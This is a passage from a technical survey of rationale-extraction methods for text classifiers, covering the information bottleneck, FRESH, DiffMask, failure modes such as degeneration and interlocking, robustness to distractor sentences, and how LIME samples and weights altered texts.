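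Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call Gumbel-softmax a standard component of rationale extraction. They use the straight-through version, lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training, and penalise the squared difference between the number of tokens kept and a target. With BERT as both selector and predictor, their model classified IMDB film reviews with 91.2% accuracy using 9.7% of the tokens. BERT reached 91.4% on the full text, which they cut off at 256 tokens. About 25 tokens therefore gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole text, though telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones is an easy task for BERT.

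Smaller versions of BERT lost more, 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points. Dai and Goebel attribute this to a circular dependency that better gradients do not remove. The selector learns which words are useful from the predictor, but the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes to it. They therefore train a large rationale model first, then train the small one to imitate both its selections and its predictions. This raised the two small models from 88.1% to 90.6% and from 86.3% to 89.2%. Both then beat small classifiers that used the full text, but those classifiers were not trained to imitate a larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that using less text helps.

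### The information bottleneck

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, use Gumbel-softmax draws as well, after finding REINFORCE unstable. Their main change is to the cost function. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that carries as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Those two amounts are hard to compute exactly, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise a bound on them:

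E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σ_j KL(p(m_j | x) ‖ π)

The first term is the average prediction loss when the predictor q receives only the parts of the text x that the mask m keeps. Their main model selects whole sentences, so m_j is the mask entry for sentence j. The second term compares the selector's probability of keeping that sentence, p, with a fixed rate π that the designer chooses:

KL = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

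With π = 0.2, the penalty is log 5, or 1.61, for a sentence the selector is certain to keep, and log 1.25, or 0.22, for one it is certain to drop. A sentence with p = 0.2 has no penalty, because the selector has not used the text to decide about it. The penalty therefore applies to every definite decision and is largest for keeping, so a sentence is worth including only if it improves the prediction. π must be small, because if it were close to 1, the mask with the lowest penalty would keep everything.

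Paranjape and colleagues compared this with a more conventional penalty that applies only to length above the target. All the models used BERT. At test time both methods kept the same share of sentences, choosing those with the highest probabilities, so length does not explain the difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The right-hand columns give the share that each selector kept when it drew its masks freely.

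| Task | F1, full text | F1, length penalty | F1, bottleneck | Target share | Kept, length penalty | Kept, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 20% | 4% | 22% |
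| Clinical trial results | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The bottleneck comes much closer to the target length than the conventional version, but it raises F1 by only 0.4 to 2.2 points. On four of the five tasks, it still scores about 5 to 7 points below a model given the full text. The conventional version may have kept so little text because its penalty applies only above the target length, which gives the selector no reason to use its full allowance.

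The bottleneck's rationales also agreed better with human marks than the length penalty's did. But for film reviews and MultiRC, marking the entire text would have agreed even better. For film reviews, token-level agreement was 27.5 for the bottleneck and 35.1 for the whole review. In one error, the bottleneck model classified a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive, using sentences that praised the original *Babe* and mentioned the sequel's good press.

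Rationales marked by people can also help in training. When Paranjape and colleagues supplied them for a quarter of the training texts, F1 rose to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, almost matching a model that reads the full text. On film reviews, F1 rose only to 85.4.

### FRESH: separate training

Jain and colleagues avoid the gradient problem by never training the two networks together. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

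1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to score every word.
2. Turn the scores into a mask with the top-k rule or the contiguous rule.
3. Train a new classifier on the selected words alone.

The mask is fixed before the third step begins, so no gradient has to pass through it. A new text goes through the same steps of scoring, cutting and predicting.

The first step can use any method of scoring words. Jain and colleagues tested BERT's attention weights and its gradients, and named LIME as another possibility. The scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because they are used only to choose words for the second. Even if LIME's explanation of the first classifier were wrong, the second would still have used only the words that LIME selected.

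They tested FRESH on five datasets against the model of Lei and colleagues and a variant of HardKuma, both rebuilt with BERT. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, with the better of the two cutting rules for each method:

| | Film review sentences | News topics | Clinical trial results | Full film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
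| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| FRESH with attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| FRESH with gradients | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Joint training, REINFORCE | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Joint training, HardKuma | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |

With the better scoring method, FRESH beats joint training on four datasets and is within 0.01 of it on the fifth. On full film reviews and MultiRC, it scores almost as well as a model that reads the full text. The gap is largest on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only about three words.

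The spread between training runs matters at least as much as the averages. Over five runs with different random seeds, the REINFORCE model scored from 0.47 to 0.84 on the film review sentences, while FRESH with attention scored from 0.80 to 0.82. The best REINFORCE run beat every FRESH run, so joint training can find good rationales, but it doesn't do so reliably. Joint training also required a long search for suitable penalties, which Jain and colleagues had to repeat for each rationale length. FRESH needs no such search, but it still requires choosing a scoring method, and neither attention nor gradients was better everywhere.

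HardKuma's results are surprisingly poor given its success on the beer reviews. Jain and colleagues did not tune it, and they suspect that replacing dropped words with zeros disrupts BERT, especially because they left its lower layers untrained. Zeros can't be the whole explanation, since Dai and Goebel also used them with BERT and lost almost no performance on IMDB. Both joint models also tended to select all of the text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues forced them to select the set length at test time. Their comparison is good evidence that joint training is fragile, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned HardKuma would do.

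Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 full film reviews from the rationales alone. People were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages from FRESH, 87% with its scattered words, 88% with passages from the REINFORCE model, and 84% with randomly chosen passages of the same length. A random 30% of a long review is usually enough to reveal the verdict, so success on these reviews is a weak test of any selector.

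FRESH guarantees that the second classifier used only the selected words, but it does not explain why the first classifier scored those words highly. Because the first classifier has processed the whole text, its selection can also leak the label, as it can in a jointly trained model.

### Masks for a finished classifier

All the methods so far produce a new classifier that works from part of the text. The owner of an existing classifier may want to explain it rather than replace it. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) adapted the smooth mask for this purpose in a method called DiffMask.

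DiffMask runs the classifier on the full text and passes its internal states to a small network, which produces a mask. It then replaces the masked words and runs the classifier again. The replacement is a learned vector b, since a vector of zeros might mean something to the classifier:

x̂_i = z_i x_i + (1 − z_i) b

Training adjusts only the small network and b. It tries to keep as few words as possible, using a Lagrangian to hold the classifier's output within a set distance of the original. Each mask entry is a Gumbel-softmax sample that is stretched and clipped, so it can be exactly zero, as in HardKuma.

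De Cao and colleagues also used this setup to test smooth masks against REINFORCE. They used exhaustive search to find the smallest sufficient set of words in film review sentences of up to 25 words, then fitted a mask to each sentence separately with both methods. The smooth mask found an optimal solution for only 33% of sentences, but REINFORCE did so for just 9%, even with a control variate to reduce its noise. The test involved no predictor training, so the difference comes from how each method fits the mask.

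The optimum is not always a good explanation either. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest input that preserves a "yes" is a single 8, so exhaustive search discards everything else. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have used all the 8s and 1s. A word may turn out to be unnecessary even though the classifier used it, a problem De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias.

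DiffMask reduces this bias by using one small network for all texts to predict the mask from the classifier's internal states. Because the network is shared, it cannot search each text separately for a subset that happens to work. In the digit task, DiffMask kept all the 8s and 1s when it used the layer after the classifier had processed the question. On a BERT classifier of film review sentences, it masked 46% of the tokens, and F1 rose slightly from 37.9% to 38.3%.

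*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* describes MaRC, a method that optimizes a new mask for each text by gradient descent instead of training a small network to select words. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The optimization seeks a mask for which the classifier gives the chosen class a high probability from the kept part of the text and a low probability from the rest. Two further terms favour masks that keep few words and keep them in long phrases.

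To produce phrases, each word i gets a weight w_i and a width s_i, and it influences its neighbours as well as itself:

mask value of word j = σ(Σ_i w_i exp(−(i − j)²/s_i))

Suppose "superb" in "the acting is superb" has a weight of 4 and a width of 2, while the other words have weights of −1 and widths close to zero. The mask value of "superb" is 0.98. Each of the other words would have a value of 0.27 alone, but the influence of "superb" raises "is" to 0.81 and "acting" to 0.39.

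On full film reviews with a BERT classifier, this method matched human-marked phrases better than LIME, with a phrase-level F1 of 0.163 against 0.076. Removing its highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.518 on average, only slightly more than LIME's 0.496, so its main advantage is readable phrases. Each explanation takes two to three minutes because it needs hundreds of forward passes and gradient computations.

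The original tests also had the method explain the correct class, which is unknown when a classifier is in real use. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) applies the method to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, using the predicted class instead. As the title indicates, lawyers did not accept the results. Their disagreement counts against the plausibility of the rationales, but the classifier may have relied on words that a lawyer would ignore.

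Brinner and Zarrieß, who invented MaRC, later built its mask into the classifier itself. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), they train one network to classify the full text and output a mask in the same forward pass. They feed the masked text back into the network to judge the mask, but do not train the network to classify masked texts. On film reviews, the network's F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and 0.930 for a two-network rationale model. Removing the words it scored highest lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.60 for LIME. The training objective rewards almost exactly this drop, so the second result is less impressive than it looks.

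These methods avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from classifying partial texts, but they lack a rationale model's guarantee that the predictor never receives the dropped words. In a rationale model, those words can influence only which words the selector keeps. With DiffMask, MaRC or Brinner and Zarrieß's classifier, the original prediction comes from the full text, so any word could have affected it directly. The mask shows that the classifier gives a similar answer when the other words are missing or faded, but the classifier may handle altered text differently from normal text and may have reached its original answer in another way.

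## How rationale models go wrong

The words a rationale model selects may explain nothing, even though the predictor receives only those words. Training rewards any short selection that helps the predictor reach the right label, and a punctuation mark or a sentence about the wrong subject can do that. Accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard rationale model that judged the service in hotel reviews with 97.5% accuracy, although its rationales had an F1 of only 33.5 against the words people had marked. Unless stated otherwise, F1 below measures this agreement with human marks, and 100 is perfect.

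### Degeneration

In degeneration, the selector predicts the label itself and then picks a word or punctuation mark that signals it to the predictor. Suppose every review in a collection contains both commas and full stops. The selector could keep one comma if it classifies the review as negative and one full stop if it classifies it as positive. If it classifies 90% of the reviews correctly, the predictor can also reach 90% accuracy by learning which label each mark stands for. The rationale is as short as possible and predicts the label well, but it gives the reader no reason for the label.

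*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a less obvious case, in which a model used colour words as a code. The researchers trained Lei and colleagues' model on passages about the appearance of beers and penalised rationales that exceeded 20% of the words or three separate pieces. One positive review praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the model selected "dark-brown/black color" as its rationale. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that used the full passage, so the code also worked poorly on new reviews.

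When a rationale degenerates, the real evidence stays among the dropped words. The paper's remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from those words. The selector's cost gets an extra term:

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

Here L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin, say 0.3. If the selector keeps only a comma, both losses might be 0.3, and the term equals the margin, 0.3. If it keeps all the evidence, the complement predictor can do no better than chance. With two equally common classes, its loss is log 2, about 0.69, and the term falls to zero.

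The researchers also tried to improve accuracy by giving the selector the label that a full-text classifier had predicted. This makes degeneration more likely, because the selector then only has to signal that label. These are the results for beer appearance when each model kept 10% of the words:

| Selector | Accuracy | Precision of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Standard, with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
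| Given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Given a predicted label, with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector the label brought accuracy close to the 87.6% of a full-text classifier, but precision fell by 18 percentage points. The complement predictor restored nearly all of the lost precision and lowered accuracy by about one point.

The complement predictor did not move all the evidence into the rationale, however. On the passages about appearance alone, a network could still classify 73.6% of the reviews correctly from the dropped words, down from 85.8% without the remedy but far above the 51% it would get with no words at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* that the complement predictor pushes useful words into the rationale but does nothing to keep noise out, so a selector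 could keep the evidence and add a comma as a signal.

### Interlocking

A rationale model can also get stuck on poor words without any code. If the selector starts badly, the predictor adapts to those selections and then performs poorly on better words, which it has never received. The selector therefore gets a lower loss by continuing to select the poor words.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 is more informative. The entries here are invented losses, so lower is better:

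| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But if both networks start with sentence 2, their loss is 2, and neither can lower it alone. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Changing the selector gradually does not help either. Let π be the probability that the selector keeps sentence 1. The average loss is 20 − 19π with the predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 2 + 8π with the other predictor. Even if the model always used the better of these two predictors, the loss would rise from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3 before falling to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it would stay at π = 0. The paper proves that, with the best predictor for each selector, the loss is always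 a concave function of the selection probabilities. Such a function can have a separate local minimum at each extreme.

The researchers then deliberately caused interlocking. They first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance, and then trained both networks together to predict the aroma rating. After 10 rounds of first-sentence training, the final rationales had an F1 of 61.5. After 20 rounds, F1 was 11.0, and the selector chose the first sentence in 80.5% of the test reviews. Accuracy fell much less, from 82.6% to 76.8%.

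Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probability of keeping it. Even a sentence the selector is unlikely to keep usually has some weight, so this predictor can learn from it, and its gradients can raise the selector's probability of keeping that sentence. Training also penalises disagreement between the two predictors. At test time the model uses just the ordinary predictor, which receives only the rationale.

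After 20 rounds of the bad start, A2R reached an F1 of 46.3 for aroma, compared with 11.0 for the standard model. For palate, A2R failed completely, scoring 0.6, the same as the standard model. A version that trained the selector with the soft weights alone also failed, so the researchers suspected that the predictor's gradients had almost vanished.

With normal training, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. This pattern supports the diagnosis of interlocking, because the standard model often selected sentences about the beer overall in the early rounds for aroma and palate, whereas the researchers found no severe interlocking for appearance.

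*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R is not guaranteed to escape interlocking and has an extra setting to tune. FRESH avoids the problem because it fixes the selection before the final predictor starts training. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, also train the two networks separately, using genetic search instead of joint gradient descent. Their model outperformed several competitors on one synthetic and one real benchmark.

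### Correlations in the data

Even perfect training can select the wrong words if they predict the label as well as the right ones. In the notation of *Invariant Rationalization*, a standard rationale model looks for the mask m that maximises

I(Y; Z), where Z = m ⊙ X

subject to limits on the rationale's length and number of pieces. X is the text, Y is the label and Z is the rationale. I(Y; Z) is their mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which measures how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label.

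The paper constructs an example in which a beer review has three sentences, each either favourable or unfavourable, and the label is the smell rating. The rating depends on the sentence about smell, and the sentence giving the overall verdict depends on the rating. The sentence about palate agrees with the other two when they agree, and is otherwise equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each sentence matches the rating 90% of the time, so each has the same mutual information with it, about 0.53 bits, and the objective does not favour the one about smell.

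The proposed repair, invariant rationalization, uses data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. Suppose a favourable sentence about smell appears in 50% of one brand's reviews and 60% of another's. For both brands, reviews with that sentence have a 90% chance of a good rating. With a favourable overall verdict, the chance is 90% for the first brand but 92.6% for the second, and with a favourable palate sentence, it is 90% and 91.2%. Only the smell sentence has the same relationship with the rating in both environments.

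The method exploits this by training two predictors on the rationale and giving only one of them the environment label. If knowing the brand improves the prediction, the meaning of the rationale must vary between brands, so the method penalizes the selector. Every text needs a suitable environment label. The environments must differ enough to reveal the false cues, while the true cue must mean the same thing in all of them.

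Invariant rationalization had a small benefit in a later comparison. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) used beer reviews with the correlations between ratings left in. For aroma, the F1 was 41.8 for the standard model and 44.1 for invariant rationalization.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Removing correlations from the data, as Lei and colleagues did with the beer reviews, does not solve the whole problem, because Liu, Niu and colleagues show that the selector can create new ones. Suppose again that every review contains commas and full stops, so the presence of either mark is unrelated to the label. An untrained selector might happen to keep a full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. If the classes are equally common, a review with a selected full stop now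 has a 60% chance of being positive. The predictor learns this correlation, and its gradients push the selector to strengthen it. A chance imbalance can grow this way until the selector's choice of punctuation signals the label.

In symbols, P(Y | Z) equals P(Y) in the original data, but P(Y | Z, g) does not, where g is the selector that produced the sample. Liu, Niu and colleagues attribute degeneration to this difference, which they say earlier work overlooked.

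To demonstrate the effect, they made a selector keep a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on the fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, which they take as evidence that the fragments contained little sentiment.

Neither figure is conclusive. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training fragments. The full-text classifier had never been trained on fragments and may have missed sentiment in them. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%, although this was for appearance rather than aroma.

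Their second test is more convincing. They trained an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. The attacker can fool a predictor that treats a full stop as positive by selecting a full stop from a negative review. It can't fool a predictor that relies on words like "superb" this way, because a thoroughly negative review contains no such words. The attacks usually succeeded against a standard rationale model.

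The attacker also provides the repair. During training, the predictor has to give every class equal probability when it receives the attacker's words, so a full stop stops being useful as a signal. Real evidence survives this even if it sometimes occurs in reviews of the other class. Suppose "superb" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and that the selector and the attacker choose it whenever they can. The predictor then settles at

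1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.9

as the probability that "superb" indicates a positive review.

With this training, attacks succeeded only about half the time, no better than guessing. Rationales improved for all three beer aspects at all three lengths tested. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8, for appearance with 10% of the words, and the smallest was from 58.8 to 59.7, for palate with 20%. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the small gains may be due to chance.

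### Checking the rationale against the full text

A predictor that has learned a private code should have trouble with an ordinary review, which contains every possible signal at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues found this in hotel reviews. Their standard model predicted well from its own rationales, but when they gave its predictor the full reviews, it classified only 1% of the positive service reviews as positive, and none of the positive cleanliness reviews.

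Their method, DAR, first trains a classifier on full texts and then freezes it. The selector's rationale goes to both the ordinary predictor and the frozen classifier, and the selector has to minimise the loss of both:

loss of predictor on Z + loss of frozen classifier on Z + length and continuity penalties

The frozen classifier cannot learn a code. If full stops were unrelated to the label in the original reviews, selecting one will not make the classifier confident in the correct label.

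DAR's ordinary predictor handled most full reviews well despite never seeing one in training, so unfamiliar length alone does not explain the standard predictor's failure. On the beer reviews, DAR reached an F1 of 79.8 for appearance, 74.4 for aroma and 66.6 for palate, compared with 72.9, 70.0 and 58.0 for the best earlier methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a bad start by first training the selector to keep the first word of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones. DAR still found the relevant words, but the standard model never recovered.

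DAR has its own weaknesses. If the frozen classifier has learned from the data that praise for a beer's taste predicts a good smell rating, it will accept that praise as a rationale for smell. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had filtered. The frozen classifier is also trained only on complete texts, so its predictions on fragments may be unreliable.

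### BERT and larger language models

Replacing the small recurrent networks in early rationale models with BERT often makes the rationales worse, even though BERT is a stronger classifier. Yuan and colleagues compared the two on reviews of beer aroma. FR and G-RAT are meant to prevent the failures described above. FR shares one network between the selector and predictor, while G-RAT adds a module to guide the selector.

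| Design | F1 with recurrent network | F1 with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Invariant rationalization | 44.1 | 33.2 |
| FR | 50.2 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 38.4 |

Many of the BERT rationales were nearly meaningless. For 47.7% of the test reviews, the standard model with BERT predicted the right label even though its rationale included at most 20% of the human-marked words and was at least 30% punctuation or function words, such as articles and prepositions.

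Yuan and colleagues blame the way BERT builds its word vectors. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. They measured the variance of the vectors within a text and confirmed that the vectors are much more alike by the last layer. A selector that works from these vectors cannot easily distinguish "superb" from "the". BERT is also better at exploiting correlations between aspects. A BERT classifier trained to predict appearance ratings predicted the aroma and palate ratings better than a recurrent classifier that predicted appearance equally well.

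Their fix, PLMR, selects words in the middle of the network, where the vectors still differ. The first 7 of BERT's 12 layers act as the selector, discarding words in two stages, and the remaining layers act as the predictor. An additional loss compares predictions from the rationale with predictions from the full text. With 10% of the words selected, PLMR had an F1 of 64.0 for aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier BERT method. It still reached 59.5 without the full-text comparison, so most of the improvement came from the new selector.

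However, sharing one network could let information about the dropped words reach the predictor. If the later layers receive word vectors from layer 7, those vectors already contain that information. The paper's formulas would avoid this by giving the predictor a masked copy of the original text, but the paper also describes the two parts as a single network, so it is unclear which input the predictor receives.

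Similar word vectors cannot be the only problem, since Liu, Wang and colleagues improved BERT's rationales without moving the selector to an earlier layer. On beer appearance, their method, DAR, raised the rationales' F1 from 20.5 to 72.8, while accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.9%. High accuracy with BERT, such as Dai and Goebel's 91.2% on film reviews, is therefore weak evidence that the selected words are good reasons.

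Liu, Niu and colleagues also tried using a large language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to produce rationales. After fine-tuning on the labels, its F1 was 60.2 for appearance, 59.8 for aroma and 50.4 for palate. Their small recurrent model with the attacker reached 57.8, 66.6 and 62.0 using about 10% of the words. With two solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama scored between 15.7 and 20.6 on the beer reviews but roughly matched the small model on hotel reviews. Llama received the whole review and wrote the label before the rationale, so nothing made the label depend on the words it quoted. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and much stronger models now exist, but used this way they would not be rationale models either.

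### The dispute over "faithful by construction"

A common claim about rationale models is that they are faithful by construction, as in the title of Jain and colleagues' paper on FRESH, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* bases this claim on what it calls certification of exclusion, the guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction.

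The predictor doesn't see the dropped words, but they can still affect its answer through the selector. Take a review that calls a beer "pretty gross" and a selector that uses punctuation to encode the label. The selector drops "pretty gross" and keeps a comma, and the predictor outputs "negative". If someone changes the dropped words to "really gorgeous", the selector may keep a full stop instead, and the output becomes "positive". The dropped words determined the output through the choice of punctuation mark, but the rationale doesn't show this.

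Critics have pointed out that the reason for the selection stays hidden. Liu, Niu and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021) for the principle that an explanation should also match what people take it to mean. A reader shown "yellow" as the reason for a bad rating will assume the reviewer disliked the colour, even if the model uses the word only as a signal. Liu, Niu and colleagues also describe work by Zheng and colleagues (2022), who argued on philosophical and experimental grounds that degeneration is more complicated than researchers had assumed and that some of the repairs are not guaranteed to prevent it.

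Liu, Wang and colleagues defend rationale models by arguing that training the predictor only on rationales ensures faithfulness, so researchers can concentrate on plausibility. But this argument covers only the predictor, not the part of the model that selects the rationale. A rationale consisting of a comma can be completely faithful to what the predictor used and still leave out why the model reached its answer.

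*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* acknowledges the criticism and suggests that A2R's attention weights make the selector easier to interpret. But attention weights are a disputed form of explanation, and they don't show why the selector gave a word a high weight.

Liu, Niu and colleagues give up part of the claim by saying that a rationale should explain how texts relate to labels in the data, not how a particular model works. By that standard, a punctuation code fails even if it describes the predictor correctly.

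The exclusion guarantee is still useful because it lets the reader know exactly which words the predictor received. A rationale of one comma is an obvious sign that something is wrong, but one made of colour words is more dangerous because readers can mistake it for a real reason.

### Distracting text

A model that discards irrelevant words might also resist text that someone adds to mislead it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by adding a sentence at the beginning or end of each text without changing the correct answer. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review. They compared a BERT classifier that used the full text with two rationale models built on BERT. One was Paranjape and colleagues' information bottleneck, and the other was SPECTRA, which computes its mask without random draws. The scores are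 accuracy, except for SQuAD, a question-answering task scored by the F1 of the answers:

| Task | Full text, before and after | Bottleneck, before and after | SPECTRA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
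| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Under attack, the rationale models' scores fell less than the full-text classifier's on every task except hotel reviews. Chen and colleagues count the smaller drop as greater robustness, but the rationale models often started from a lower score. After the attack, both rationale models were clearly ahead of the full-text classifier only on beer reviews, though the bottleneck model was also ahead on fact checking. The full-text classifier still had the best score on question answering.

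The defence depends on the selector dropping the added sentence. In the hotel reviews, the bottleneck selected the added adjective 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", words that also occur in real remarks about cleanliness. In the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. The position of the added sentence also matters. On SQuAD, a sentence added at the end lowered the bottleneck's score from 77.1 to 72.1, while one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9.

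Training on rationales marked by people made the bottleneck less robust. On MultiRC, it found more of the right sentences, but it also selected the added sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. Training it to ignore irrelevant text did help. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for keeping them. On fact checking, this raised the bottleneck's accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its accuracy without an attack, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the misleading ones in the test.

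## How LIME explains one prediction by deleting words

LIME deletes random words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. It needs only those outputs, not the classifier's parameters or gradients, so the same software can explain naïve Bayes, a fine-tuned BERT or a prompted language model. This generality has made it very popular. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

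Ribeiro also published LIME as a software package, whose defaults differ from the paper in a few places.

### The objective and the algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation of a text x as the solution to

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's probability for one class, and the surrogate model g comes from G, a family of models that a person can read, such as small decision trees or linear models. L measures how poorly g approximates f on altered copies of x, and π_x gives more weight to copies close to x. Ω measures how complicated g is. The best g is therefore simple and accurate near x, though it may be useless for other texts.

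For text, they use linear models, g(z′) = w·z′, where z′ is a mask with a 1 for each word still present in the copy z. L is the weighted squared error over the set Z of all copies:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_{z in Z} π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Ω is zero if at most K words have nonzero weights and infinite otherwise, so the explanation can include at most K words.

The algorithm has seven steps:

1. List the distinct words in the text.
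2. Draw how many of them to delete, then draw which ones.
3. Delete those words wherever they occur.
4. Run the classifier on the resulting copy and record its probability for the class.
5. Compute the copy's closeness to the original text.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 for all N copies, choose K words and fit their weights.
7. Show the words with the largest weights.

### Making the copies

LIME's source code splits a text at spaces and punctuation. This gives eight distinct words for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." The two occurrences of "is" count as one word, but "The" and "the" count as two because the code is case-sensitive. The code also splits contractions at the apostrophe, so "doesn't" becomes "doesn" and "t".

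By default, LIME keeps punctuation in every copy and never assigns it a weight. If a classifier relied on commas, as the predictor in a degenerate rationale model can, the explanation could not show it.

For each copy, the code draws a number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random. If it draws 2 and picks "is" and "thin", it deletes both occurrences of "is", leaving "The plot but the acting superb." The mask over the eight distinct words is then 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

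LIME first draws how many words to delete, which spreads the copies evenly from nearly complete to nearly empty. If it instead tossed a coin for each word, about 96% of the copies of a text with 100 distinct words would keep between 40 and 60 of them. With LIME's method, only 21% do. LIME's version for images does toss a coin for each patch of the image.

By default, LIME uses 5,000 copies of the text, including one unaltered copy, and runs a forward pass on each. The film review has only 256 possible masks, so most of its copies are repeats, and about 625 contain no words. A text with 100 distinct words has more than 10³⁰ possible masks, so two runs on it will use almost entirely different copies and can produce different weights.

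LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so the word gets a single weight even if it matters in one place and not in another. The LIME package has an option that treats each position separately and replaces deleted words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". According to the documentation, this option is only for classifiers that use word order. Recurrent networks, BERT and large language models all use word order, but users have to switch the option on.

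### Weighting copies by closeness

LIME measures how far a copy is from the original by the cosine distance between their masks, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The original's mask is all ones. If the text has d distinct words and the copy lacks s of them, the distance is

1 − (d − s)/(√d · √(d − s)) = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, write the copy's weight as

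π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth. A larger bandwidth makes the weight fall more slowly as more words disappear. The default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the package because the code multiplies distances by 100. These are the weights at the default bandwidth:

| Distinct words deleted | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
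| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |
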